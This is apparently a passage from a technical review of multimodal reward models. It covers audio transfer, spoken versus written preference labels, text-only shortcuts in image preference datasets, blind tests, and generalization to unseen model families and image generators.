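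None of GPT-4o's criteria concerned audio, so the reward model must have learned to follow written criteria from text and images and then applied that ability to questions about sound. This is the project's clearest evidence of transfer to audio.

### Why the audio evidence is thin

The benchmark has 357 items with answers about audio and 411 with generated sound. A gain of 5.7 points on the first set is about 20 items. The sets probably contain fewer distinct pairs than items, because each audio pair has about three criteria. If each criterion counts as its own item, each set has only about 130 distinct pairs.

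The audio items also come from very few generators. The benchmark's statistics list two models for the answers about audio, Qwen-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the main text mentions four. They list only one model, Tango, for all the generated sound, compared with 27 for the generated images. With answers from only two models, a reward model could do well on the answers about audio just by giving higher scores to Gemini's style. A good score on Tango's clips may not carry over to speech or to another sound generator.

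Only seven of the models that Jin and colleagues tested could take audio. Their reward model came first on both audio tasks. The next best scores came from models that are now old. An audio version of GPT-4o scored 71.0% on answers about audio, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60.9% on generated sound.

The small number of models also limits what we can infer from the correlations between tasks. Jin and colleagues checked whether models that do well on one task also do well on another. Scores correlate at 0.81 to 0.91 among understanding tasks (text replies, answers about images and answers about videos) and at 0.57 to 0.85 among generation tasks (images, video and 3D objects). Jin and colleagues conclude that reward models learn patterns shared within each group.

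The audio results neither support nor refute that conclusion. Scores on answers about audio correlate at only 0.21 with scores on text replies, 0.33 with answers about images, 0.02 with answers about videos, and −0.19 with generated sound, the other audio task. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and the highest one involving audio is 0.73, between generated sound and text replies. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence of transfer, because a generally capable model tends to do well on everything.

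### Text prompts read aloud

Kong and colleagues tested Omni-RRM on Audio-HH-RLHF, which presents HH-RLHF prompts in synthetic speech and keeps the labels that people gave to the written conversations. Omni-RRM-7B scored 66.8%, compared with 62.4% for its backbone and 66.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the written version of HH-RLHF, Omni-RRM-7B beat its backbone by 2.2 points, half its 4.4-point gain on the spoken version. If the two tests use similar items, about half of the audio gain is a general improvement in judging replies.

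Audio-HH-RLHF also differs from Omni-RRM's audio training data in that it contains only clean synthetic speech. The training pairs came from Clotho-AQA, a set of questions about recordings of everyday sounds, and the two teachers disagreed on them more often than on image or video pairs. The test therefore gives some evidence of transfer from one kind of audio to another, but none about whether Omni-RRM learned to judge answers about everyday sounds.

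### The same words, read and heard

Keeping text labels for speech assumes that people would make the same choice if they heard the replies. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested this in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 prompts, each with two model replies, from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. One group of participants read the replies and another heard them in a neutral synthetic voice. Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text and rated replies from 1 to 100. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and each reply had about nine ratings in each modality.

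The average ratings were fairly reliable. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if ratings vary only because of raters and chance, and 1 if they vary only because the replies differ. The correlation for average ratings was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, compared with 0.31 and 0.24 for a single rater.

But the two groups preferred the same reply on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is indistinguishable from the 50 expected by chance.

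Some disagreement would occur even if modality made no difference, because nine ratings leave some noise. If the difference between two replies were measured as reliably as the ratings themselves, two such panels with identical underlying preferences should agree on about 78% of prompts. Differences are usually noisier than single ratings, so the true ceiling on agreement is probably lower. A second panel of readers would have measured that ceiling directly.

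Noise doesn't explain everything, because a statistical model fitted the ratings much better when the effect of modality could vary by prompt. Hearing the replies had no consistent effect, but it typically shifted the gap between two replies by about 13 points, in either direction depending on the prompt.

Much of the disagreement came from the 40 prompts that make sense only with the previous turn. The preferred reply changed on 68% of those, compared with 35% of the self-contained prompts. Longer replies got higher ratings in both modalities, but the effect was about 40% larger in text, where a reader can skim and see at a glance which reply is longer.

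Models wrote the replies to be read, and replies written to be heard might give different results. The voice also matters. When listeners picked a winner, they rated it an average of 28 points above the other reply, compared with 42 points for readers. A more expressive voice closed about 61% of this gap on a standardised scale, though it also differed in speaker, speed and software.

### How the synthetic ratings compared

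Broukhim and colleagues also collected ratings from GPT-4o for the written replies and from its audio version for the spoken ones. These ratings differed from the average human rating by 12.3 points in audio and 14.3 in text. Ratings from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash were also closer to human ratings in audio than in text.

Although the error is smaller in audio, it is a larger share of the average winning margin (44%, compared with 34% in text) because listeners' margins were smaller too. But GPT-4o's ratings averaged about 10 points above the human ones in both modalities, and a constant excess like that cancels out when a judge compares two replies. So we can't infer from the error how often the synthetic ratings pick the right winner.

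Human raters tended to agree more with one another when GPT-4o rated two replies very differently, though the rank correlation was only 0.23 in audio and 0.38 in text. Broukhim and colleagues suggest collecting two human ratings when the gap between GPT-4o's ratings is wide and three when it is narrow. They propose defining a wide gap as more than 9 points in audio and more than 23 in text.

### What this implies for labels carried over from text

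Suppose a reward model matches text labels on a share a of pairs, and text labels match listeners' preferences on a share q. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the reward model matches listeners on

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

of pairs. The first term covers pairs where the reward model and the text label are both right for speech, and the second covers pairs where the reward model disagrees with a label that is wrong for speech.

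With q = 0.53, a reward model that reproduced every text label would match listeners 53% of the time, and one that matched 66.8% of text labels would match listeners 51% of the time. On the self-contained prompts alone, where q = 0.65, the second model would match listeners 55% of the time. Multiplying a gain in agreement with text labels by 2q − 1 gives the gain in agreement with listeners, so a 4.4-point gain becomes 0.3 points at q = 0.53 and 1.3 points at q = 0.65.

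These figures are rough and probably pessimistic. The study has only 100 prompts, and noise in the ratings lowers q. Mismatches are also unlikely to be independent, since a reward model and a change of modality should both cause the most mismatches on pairs of nearly equal replies. Broukhim and colleagues found more agreement between the modalities when the gap between replies was large, so labels from such pairs should transfer better.

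The calculation doesn't apply directly to Audio-HH-RLHF, because Kong and colleagues converted only the prompts to speech. A person who asks a question aloud and reads the answer may well want the same answer as someone who typed the question. The risk is larger for developers who convert both prompts and replies to speech to train a voice assistant.

Audio-HH-RLHF has a different problem, which is that its original labels are noisy. Broukhim and colleagues cite a 63% agreement rate between individual raters on the helpfulness and harmlessness data behind HH-RLHF. If raters err independently and equally often, each is right about 75% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only about 75% against single-rater labels. Omni-RRM's 66.8% is about 8 points below that ceiling.

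### Model-written reports about speech

Two projects from November 2026 train directly on audio and get much of their supervision from AI models. *REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents a generative reward model that compares two synthetic readings of the same Chinese text and picks the one that sounds more lifelike.

Song and colleagues take their 11,947 training pairs from SpeechJudge, a public dataset with human preferences. Two audio models, Qwen3.5-Omni and Step-Audio-R1.1, first separately describe how the two readings in a pair differ, while a third model matches each character of the text to a time in the recording. A coordinating model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, looks for conflicts and has the audio models recheck particular moments, such as a disputed pause. It then writes a report that links each observation to a time and ends with a verdict. Song and colleagues keep the report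 only if the verdict matches the human label, and use supervised fine-tuning to train MiMo-Audio to write such reports.

People therefore checked the verdicts in both training and testing. On 400 pairs from SpeechJudge's own test set, accuracy rose from 68.4% for the backbone to 84.4%. The harder test has 207 new pairs from four recent speech systems that were absent from training. Ten annotators judged each pair, and the team kept only pairs on which at least seven agreed. On this test, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 65.4%, slightly below Qwen3.5-Omni (67.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (67.3%). With 207 pairs, those differences are too small to rank the three models.

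Song and colleagues did not have people check the reports. They criticise earlier work because an explanation can support the right verdict while describing something that isn't in the audio, but their own filter also tests only the verdict. Having two models cross-examine each other should remove some false observations, but not those that both models make. Song and colleagues also did not compare their model with one trained on the same human labels without reports, so the gain may come more from the labels than from the reports.

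### A model that labels its own sound

*CROSSFEED* (Lin and Lee, 2026) starts with a model that can both interpret and generate audio. The model writes 5,000 captions, transcripts and dialogue scripts, turns them into sound, and rates the results. The method uses no human labels, outside recordings or separate teacher.

Each label is the average of two ratings. For the first, the model gives a probability to each score from 1 to 5, and the rating is the average score weighted by those probabilities. For the second, the model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clip is a real, high-quality recording, and its probability of "yes" is converted to the same scale. If the first rating is 3.4 and the probability of "yes" is 0.7, the second rating is 4 × 0.7 + 1 = 3.8, and the label is 3.6. The model then trains to predict these labels in a single step.

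The improved judge picks preference pairs from eight versions of each clip, and these pairs train the model's own generation. A clip is preferred to another if it is at least as good on two criteria and clearly better on one. Other pairs need no judge. For example, the model changes "seventy" to "seventeen" in a sentence and generates speech for both versions. Each recording is the preferred answer to its own sentence and the rejected answer to the other. The label is known in advance, as with the edited captions of Li, Fan and colleagues, provided the model said the right word.

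Lin and Lee tested how well the judging matched existing ratings by human listeners, using two starting models, UNISON and Audex-2B. The table gives the average correlation with those ratings. The "before" figures already combine both rating methods, so the gains come from training.

| What the model judges | UNISON before | UNISON after | Audex-2B before | Audex-2B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between sound and caption | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
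| Sound quality | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Speech quality | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The gains are modest but consistent. On BVCC, a speech-quality dataset, Audex-2B reached a correlation of 0.61, up from 0.56 with the first rating method alone and no training. Flex-Judge's text training produced a correlation of just 0.08 on the same dataset.

The evidence for better generation is weaker, because people did not listen to the new clips. Lin and Lee relied instead on automatic measures and on CoTTAGE, a judge model they had helped develop. Some of the automatic measures are fairly direct. For example, on a set of difficult English sentences, a speech recogniser got 18.4% of the words in UNISON's speech wrong, down from 20.3%.

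Audex-2B had poor control over timing before it was trained on its own output, and the training did not fix this. Its average error in the length of requested sounds rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.07, while a silent clip would have had a lower error of 2.54. Lin and Lee suggest that this poor control limits what the model can learn from its own clips. If none of the eight versions has the right length, the model learns little about length from the best one.

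## New datasets and the problem of text-only shortcuts

A reward model can fail on new data even when the modality and the type of task stay the same. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured this with three public datasets of text answers about images. They trained one scalar reward model on each dataset, with the same backbone (InternVL2-8B) and the Bradley–Terry loss, then tested each model on held-out pairs from all three datasets.

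### Three datasets and a transfer test

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gathered 82,400 prompts and had at least four models from a pool of 12 answer each one. GPT-4V then rated the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and the answer with the higher average rating in each pair was labelled the preferred one. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another.

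POVID, introduced in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024), builds preference pairs without a judge. It takes 17,000 existing answers as the preferred ones and has GPT-4V rewrite each with plausible errors to make the rejected one. The preferred answers are also machine-written, since they come from LLaVA's training data, which was generated with a text-only GPT-4 (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

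In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked human annotators to correct the false parts of a model's answers. The corrected answer is preferred to the original. Their paper describes 1,400 prompts, but Li, Wen and colleagues used a larger release with about 5,700.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
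| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own datasets and 68.1% on the other two. The POVID model ranked all of its own test pairs correctly but scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, which is indistinguishable from guessing on a test of 400 pairs.

The VLFeedback model transferred best and did slightly better on POVID than on its own test set, possibly because POVID's deliberate errors are easy to spot. Both datasets also draw on LLaVA's prompts, so POVID was not entirely new to this model.

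VLFeedback is by far the largest of the three datasets, but size doesn't seem to explain its advantage. A model trained on just 3,000 of its prompts averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full 79,000. (Each prompt has several answers, so the reduced set may still contain more pairs than RLHF-V.)

### Training and testing without the image

To find the cause, Li, Wen and colleagues removed the images from training, from testing, or from both. The table gives accuracy on each model's own dataset.

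| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | — |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

Models that had no images at any stage lost only 1.2 points, so the wording of the answers is enough to predict most labels in all three datasets. The last row is more worrying because those models were trained with every image and still did almost as well without them at test time.

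Some of what the text-only models learned is legitimate. A reader can often tell without the photograph that an answer is incoherent or off topic, and that skill should carry over to other datasets. But the models did poorly on datasets they had not trained on, so a lot of what they learned was text-only shortcuts, which are cues in the text that are specific to one dataset.

The RLHF-V result is surprising because Yu, Yao and colleagues designed their method to avoid such cues. They divide the difference between two answers into the behaviour people prefer, shallow features that happen to correlate with the label, and random variation in wording. Correcting only the false segments was supposed to leave only the difference in preferred behaviour. The text-only model's 85.5% suggests that the answers still differ considerably in shallow features.

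### Shortcut-failure degradation

Li, Wen and colleagues then measured how much the ordinary reward models depend on these shortcuts on new data. They used a text-only model trained on the same pairs to split a new test set into pairs it ranked correctly and pairs it ranked incorrectly. Their measure, shortcut-failure degradation, is the ordinary model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

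Suppose a new test set has 100 pairs and the text-only model ranks 60 of them correctly. The ordinary model gets 51 of those 60 right (85%) but only 18 of the other 40 (45%). Its overall accuracy of 69% looks respectable, but its shortcut-failure degradation is 85 − 45 = 40 points.

In the six transfers between datasets, the measured values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The ordinary models tended to fail on the same pairs as models trained without images.

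This measure probably overstates the dependence somewhat. Some pairs are mislabelled or hard, and any two models tend to both get those wrong. Splitting the test set with a second model that does use images would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty alone.

### How editing leaves a trace

POVID shows how a text-only shortcut can arise. One of its prompts asks whether a person is standing next to water. The preferred answer says yes and mentions a sunset, a lake and open sky. To create the rejected version, GPT-4V moved the man to an ice field, added a few distant buildings, and changed the answer to no.

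The buildings have nothing to do with the question. Li, Wen and colleagues conclude from cases like this that GPT-4V often adds irrelevant description when it inserts errors, and that reward models learn to give responses with such description lower scores. This shortcut works on POVID regardless of what the photograph shows.

Another pair describes two men in a boat. GPT-4V erroneously adds fishing poles, which the rewritten answer mentions three times. Fishing poles are plausible in a boat, so common sense wouldn't expose the error, but the repetition might.

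GPT-4V edits only the rejected answers, so any sign of editing reveals the label. RLHF-V shows that human editing of one side has the same weakness. An edit that changes a single fact leaves fewer signs of editing.

Answer length is a cruder cue, and whether longer or shorter answers are preferred depends on the dataset. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to favour shorter answers would therefore get about two-thirds of RLHF-V wrong. But length can't be the only cue the text-only models use. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in each test set, these models lost only a little accuracy on test pairs from the datasets they were trained on.

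A dataset with shortcuts can still contain useful labels. When Li, Xie and colleagues trained a policy on VLFeedback's answers with the longest always marked as best, its score on a visual perception test fell from 1,439 to 1,334. With GPT-4V's actual ratings, the score rose to 1,540 instead. The ratings evidently contain information that length does not, but a reward model can score well on VLFeedback without learning all of it.

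### Giving more weight to pairs that text cannot settle

The remedy that Li, Wen and colleagues propose is to train two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. Each pair's loss in the main model is multiplied by

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss).

Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. If the text-only model gives it 0.95, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.31) = 0.14. If the text-only model gives it 0.27, its loss is 1.31 and the weight is 1.31 / (1.31 + 0.31) = 0.81. The second pair counts almost six times as much as the first because the text alone favors the wrong answer, so the model needs the image to choose correctly. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so the reward model takes no more compute to run.

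Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on a model's own dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation decreased in all six transfers. The method also helped smaller backbones, with gains of 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion, compared with 10.4 at 8 billion.

The benefit extended to Best-of-N selection among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, with GPT-4o scoring the selected answers on three benchmarks.

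| Training data and method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

In three cases, selection with an ordinary reward model gave a lower score than no selection. With reweighting, selection raised the score every time, though on LLaVA-Bench the POVID model's advantage was only half a point.

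A gap of nearly 12 points remains between familiar and new datasets, perhaps partly because reweighting can only emphasise pairs already in the data. The text-only model gets 99.5% of POVID right, so if the training pairs resemble the test pairs, only about 80 of the 16,336 training pairs contradict the shortcut by the end of training. Using a larger model doesn't solve this either, since ordinary reward models trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V at all three sizes.

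Reweighting could also amplify labelling errors, because a text-only model will tend to disagree with incorrect labels too. This is a real risk with AI labels, and Li, Wen and colleagues do not test for it. Their method targets only shortcuts in text. They suggest that an image-only model could expose shortcuts in images in the same way, but they have not tried it.

### Judges that prefer the more informative answer

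General-purpose models that act as judges without reward training also make little use of the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on two benchmarks, and removing the image never lowered a score by more than about four points. GPT-4o's score fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench.

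Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness bias, a tendency to favour the answer that offers more facts, explanation or detail even when the image contradicts it. In one of their examples, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly states that the photograph doesn't show the name, while the other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, although the same model replies that the name can't be determined when it is asked the question directly.

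To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o read each pair without the image and pick the more informative answer. Its picks matched human choices on more than 90% of a sample. When GPT-4o judged pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge, it was right on 85.3% of those where people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of those where they preferred the less informative one. Difficulty alone can't explain the 26.3%, since a judge that just found those pairs hard would score around 50%.

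The benchmark's overall score hides the problem because the more informative answer wins 68% of the time, so a judge that always picked it would beat GPT-4o without looking at the images. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

A preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain the gap. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition until the lengths nearly matched, the gap for GPT-4o as a judge shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Padding is an imperfect control, because a repetitive answer may look worse for reasons other than length.

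Their proposed correction, BIRCH, has the judge first correct each candidate answer against the image. For example, if an answer identifies a plane as a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't establish the model, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner". The judge then merges the corrected answers into a single reference and compares the original candidates with it.

With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. Across eight judges and both benchmarks, the gains ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and the bias fell by up to 17 points. Judging took about twice as long. (Zou and colleagues corrected labelling errors in both benchmarks by hand, so these scores are not comparable with other published ones.)

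Much of the bias remains with BIRCH. GPT-4o chose the less informative answer only 45.3% of the time when that answer was the better one. The judge sometimes fails to correct an error, and sometimes prefers the more detailed answer even when the reference is sound.

A simpler version, in which the judge uses its own answer as the reference, lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by 1.4 points. It made the judge reject correct details that its own answer omitted. Omni-RRM's teachers similarly start by imagining an ideal answer, so they may make the same mistake.

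### A blind test

Developers can check for these problems by scoring the same test pairs twice, once normally and once with the image, video or sound removed. What matters is how much of the accuracy above chance survives:

retention = (accuracy without the input − 50) / (accuracy with it − 50).

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the correction for chance is necessary. A model given no images kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, both image benchmarks, which makes the two look alike. After correction, the figures were 27% and 66%.

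By this measure, the ordinary RLHF-V reward model retains (84.3 − 50) / (87.0 − 50) = 93% on its own dataset. GPT-4o retains 94% on MLLM-as-a-Judge but 71% on VL-RewardBench, where Llama-3.2-Vision-90B retains only 58%. So the small losses that Zou and colleagues report do not always mean that a judge barely uses the image, because a loss of four points is substantial for a judge that was only nine points above chance. The ratio is also noisy when accuracy is near 50%, and meaningless when it is below 50%.

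The prompt in a text-only test should not mention that anything is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when it was told there was no image and asked to guess than when it was given the question without the image and not told. When models aren't told, they often describe an image that doesn't exist and reason from it. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy under this condition on six benchmarks, two of them about video, though those figures are not corrected for chance.

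Asadi and colleagues also propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. The method would work badly for preference pairs, because three judges guessing independently would eliminate 87.5% of them by chance.

When developers remove the media input to test for text-only shortcuts, a generative reward model should write its reasons again. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a study of models that take both images and audio, found that once a model has written its response, its preference between answers depends far more on that text than on the media. For video with sound, developers should remove the picture and the soundtrack separately, since a model may rely on one and ignore the other.

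An untrained judge can also pass the blind test on a dataset full of shortcuts because it hasn't learned them. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore train a text-only model on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest, then repeat this with different parts held out until the model has answered every question. Training raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about video, but by only 4.1 on VideoMME. The procedure took 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Developers can do the same with preference pairs, keeping pairs that share an image in the same part.

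Finally, a reward model may need the image at test time without having learned anything from the images in training. To check, developers can train a second copy with plain grey images and test it on real ones. When Ye and colleagues did this with models that answer geometry questions, the grey-trained copy achieved about half of the normal training gain at 3 billion parameters and 78% at 7 billion. On questions designed to require finding a point in a plot, it achieved almost none of that gain. Li, Wen and colleagues instead left the images out of training, and their reward models lost just 1.4 points on their own datasets.

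## Responses from model families not seen in training

Besides text-only shortcuts, which are specific to a dataset, a reward model can learn cues specific to the models that produced the answers, such as a common way of opening a reply or a glossy look in generated images. A reward model that relies on these cues can fail on answers from a new model family, meaning a line of models with a common developer and usually similar training. New families appear often, so most reward models will eventually have to score answers from one.

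### Which families were new to Omni-RRM

In an appendix, Kong and colleagues write that Omni-RRM "generalizes to unseen model families and benchmarks", and give Qwen2.5, InternVL, GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA as examples, but three of those four were used in its training.

| Name | Role in training | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Generator for images, video and audio; backbone | Baseline judge; policy in the Best-of-N test |
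| LLaVA | Generator for images | A LLaVA model wrote the ShareGPT-Video answers; LLaVA-Critic is a rival judge |
| GPT-4o-mini | Teacher | Wrote some VL-RewardBench answers; baseline judge |
| InternVL | None | None |

InternVL is the only model family named that had no part in training, but the paper's experiments do not include it. GPT-4o-mini wrote none of the candidate answers used in training, but it is not entirely new to Omni-RRM, which learned to reproduce its written judgments.

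The paper does not report accuracy by model family, and its listing shows only the first version, from January 2026. Kong and colleagues may have meant the models they compared Omni-RRM with, since Qwen2.5, GPT-4o-mini and a LLaVA model appear in their results as judges. But outscoring those models as a judge does not show that Omni-RRM judges their answers well.

### The main results

The main results give some indirect evidence. Each figure is an average of three runs.

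| Model | VL-RewardBench, reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench, preference | ShareGPT-Video | Audio-HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (backbone) | 57.8% | 57.5% | 66.3% | 62.4% |
| Omni-RRM-7B | 67.1% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (teacher) | 59.8% | 61.9% | 53.9% | 58.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro (teacher) | 77.3% | 68.0% | 77.0% | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
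| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.3% | 63.5% | 72.9% | — |
| R1-Reward-7B | 65.8% | 72.3% | 58.7% | — |
| UnifiedReward-Think-7B | 66.6% | 71.4% | 77.8% | — |
| Skywork-VL Reward-7B | 60.4% | 67.4% | 59.9% | — |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 54.1% | 56.0% | — | — |

Omni-RRM averages 71.8% over the four tests, against 61.0% for its backbone. The gain is 10.8 points, or 17.7% in relative terms, which is the figure the abstract gives. Omni-RRM also leads the other open reward models on every test they share, though its leads on images are tiny. It beats R1-Reward on Multimodal RewardBench by about four pairs out of 654, and UnifiedReward-Think on VL-RewardBench by about two out of 318.

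Whether the gains count as transfer to new families depends on which models wrote the test answers. The best case is Multimodal RewardBench, for which Yasunaga and colleagues randomly picked two models per preference prompt from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B, Molmo-7B and Aria. None of these wrote training answers for Omni-RRM. GPT-4o shares a developer with one of the teachers, and Molmo-7B uses a Qwen language model, but the other four seem to come from entirely new families.

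Omni-RRM gained 15.4 points on these human-labelled pairs, its largest gain on any of the four tests. That is hard to explain without some transfer to new families. But Kong and colleagues report only the pooled score, so Omni-RRM could be much better on some families than on others.

VL-RewardBench, the other image test, is less useful here. Li, Wei and colleagues report that the answers to its reasoning questions come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so any pair from two different models includes at least one answer from an OpenAI model. The replies in Audio-HH-RLHF come from early Anthropic models, which were also new to Omni-RRM, but the gain on that dataset was only 4.4 points.

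### Who labelled ShareGPT-Video

Kong and colleagues describe the answers in their video test as "human-rated", but the source of the dataset, *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024), reports that a model rated them. One model, LLaVA-Hound, answered each question six times, and ChatGPT (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) scored each answer from 1 to 5.

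ChatGPT scored the answers without seeing the video, using a caption that GPT-4V had written from ten frames and a reference answer that ChatGPT had written from that caption. For each question, the team paired a preferred answer that scored at least 3 with a rejected answer that scored lower. This produced about 17,000 pairs, and the scoring cost less than $20.

To check the method, again without involving people, Zhang, Gui and colleagues had GPT-4V score pairs of answers for 490 videos while looking at the frames. Ignoring ties, it preferred the same answer as ChatGPT just over 70% of the time. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.47.

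Omni-RRM's 80.2% therefore measures how often it agreed with a language model that had read a short description of the video. If a dog runs through the scene between two of the ten frames, the caption leaves it out, and ChatGPT is likely to treat a correct answer that mentions the dog as a hallucination. A reward model that saw the dog and preferred that answer would lose a point.

Omni-RRM's gain over its backbone may also be smaller when measured against a better judge. If ChatGPT's labels match GPT-4V's on 70% of pairs and the mismatches are independent of Omni-RRM's errors, the 13.9-point gain in agreement with ChatGPT becomes 13.9 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 5.6 points in agreement with GPT-4V. This estimate is probably too low, because Kong and colleagues kept only pairs with a large score difference, whose labels should be more reliable.

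Omni-RRM's teacher, GPT-4o-mini, comes from the same developer as ChatGPT and GPT-4V. But GPT-4o-mini itself scored only 53.9% on this test, so resemblance to it can't explain much of Omni-RRM's good result. Omni-RRM may also have trained on some of the test videos, which could have helped it, because its training data and ShareGPT-Video both draw on ActivityNet, a collection of videos of human activities.

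One strength of the test is that LLaVA-Hound wrote both answers in every pair, so a reward model can't score higher by recognising which model wrote an answer. For the same reason, the test doesn't measure how Omni-RRM compares answers from different model families.

Omni-RRM's overall improvement doesn't depend on ShareGPT-Video. On three other tests, whose labels people made or checked, its average rises from 59.2% to 68.9%. The dataset mainly affects claims about video, including UnifiedReward's 84.0% and one of the two measurements of R1-Reward's drop, which also use it.

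### Image generators that keep improving

Two projects from 2026 directly test reward models on images from new generators, and both use human labels. *HPSv3++* (June 2026) starts from HPSv3, a scalar reward model trained on human preferences between generated images, many of them from older generators such as SDXL. It examines how well HPSv3 handles images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator that was absent from HPSv3's training data.

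Qwen-Image rendered six images for each of 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst image for each prompt twice, once for prompt-following and once for aesthetic quality. The test sets have 4,465 pairs for prompt-following and 5,720 for aesthetics.

| Reward model | Familiar data (HPDv3) | Qwen-Image, aesthetics | Qwen-Image, prompt-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, original Qwen2-VL backbone | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
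| HPSv3, newer Qwen3-VL backbone | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| The same, after training on Qwen-Image pairs | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| HPSv3++, after a second stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

With the newer backbone, accuracy is about ten points lower on Qwen-Image than on familiar data, compared with a drop of only two to four points with the original backbone. With thousands of test pairs, sampling error can't account for a ten-point drop. However, the type of comparison changed along with the generator, because HPDv3 includes comparisons between different generators, while both images in a Qwen-Image pair come from the same one.

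The original HPSv3 also had an advantage because it was used to filter the test pairs. After annotation, the researchers had HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B judge every pair, and discarded those on which both models disagreed with the human label. The filter therefore removed only pairs that HPSv3 had got wrong.

The filter could have a large effect on measured accuracy. The annotators produced 145,000 prompt-following pairs, of which 95,000 remained. If the filter removed all the others, HPSv3 agreed with people on only about 73.3% × 95/145 = 48% of the original pairs. The same calculation for aesthetics gives 53%. These are lower bounds, since the researchers also removed some pairs because of faulty prompts. Many of the discarded labels were no doubt human mistakes, but the filter also removes pairs that both models misjudge because of a shared blind spot, and those pairs matter most when testing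 a new generator.

The first stage of the remedy is further training on Qwen-Image pairs, with a safeguard against forgetting. At each step, the researchers compute two gradients, which are the directions in which the weights would have to move to reduce the loss on new data and on old data. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the new gradient:

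g_projected = g_new − (g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) g_old.

In two dimensions, if g_old = (1, 0) and g_new = (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the formula gives (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). The update keeps the part that helps with the new images and drops the part that would undo earlier learning. This stage raised accuracy on Qwen-Image by 7.5 and 12.4 points and lowered accuracy on familiar data by 1.1 points.

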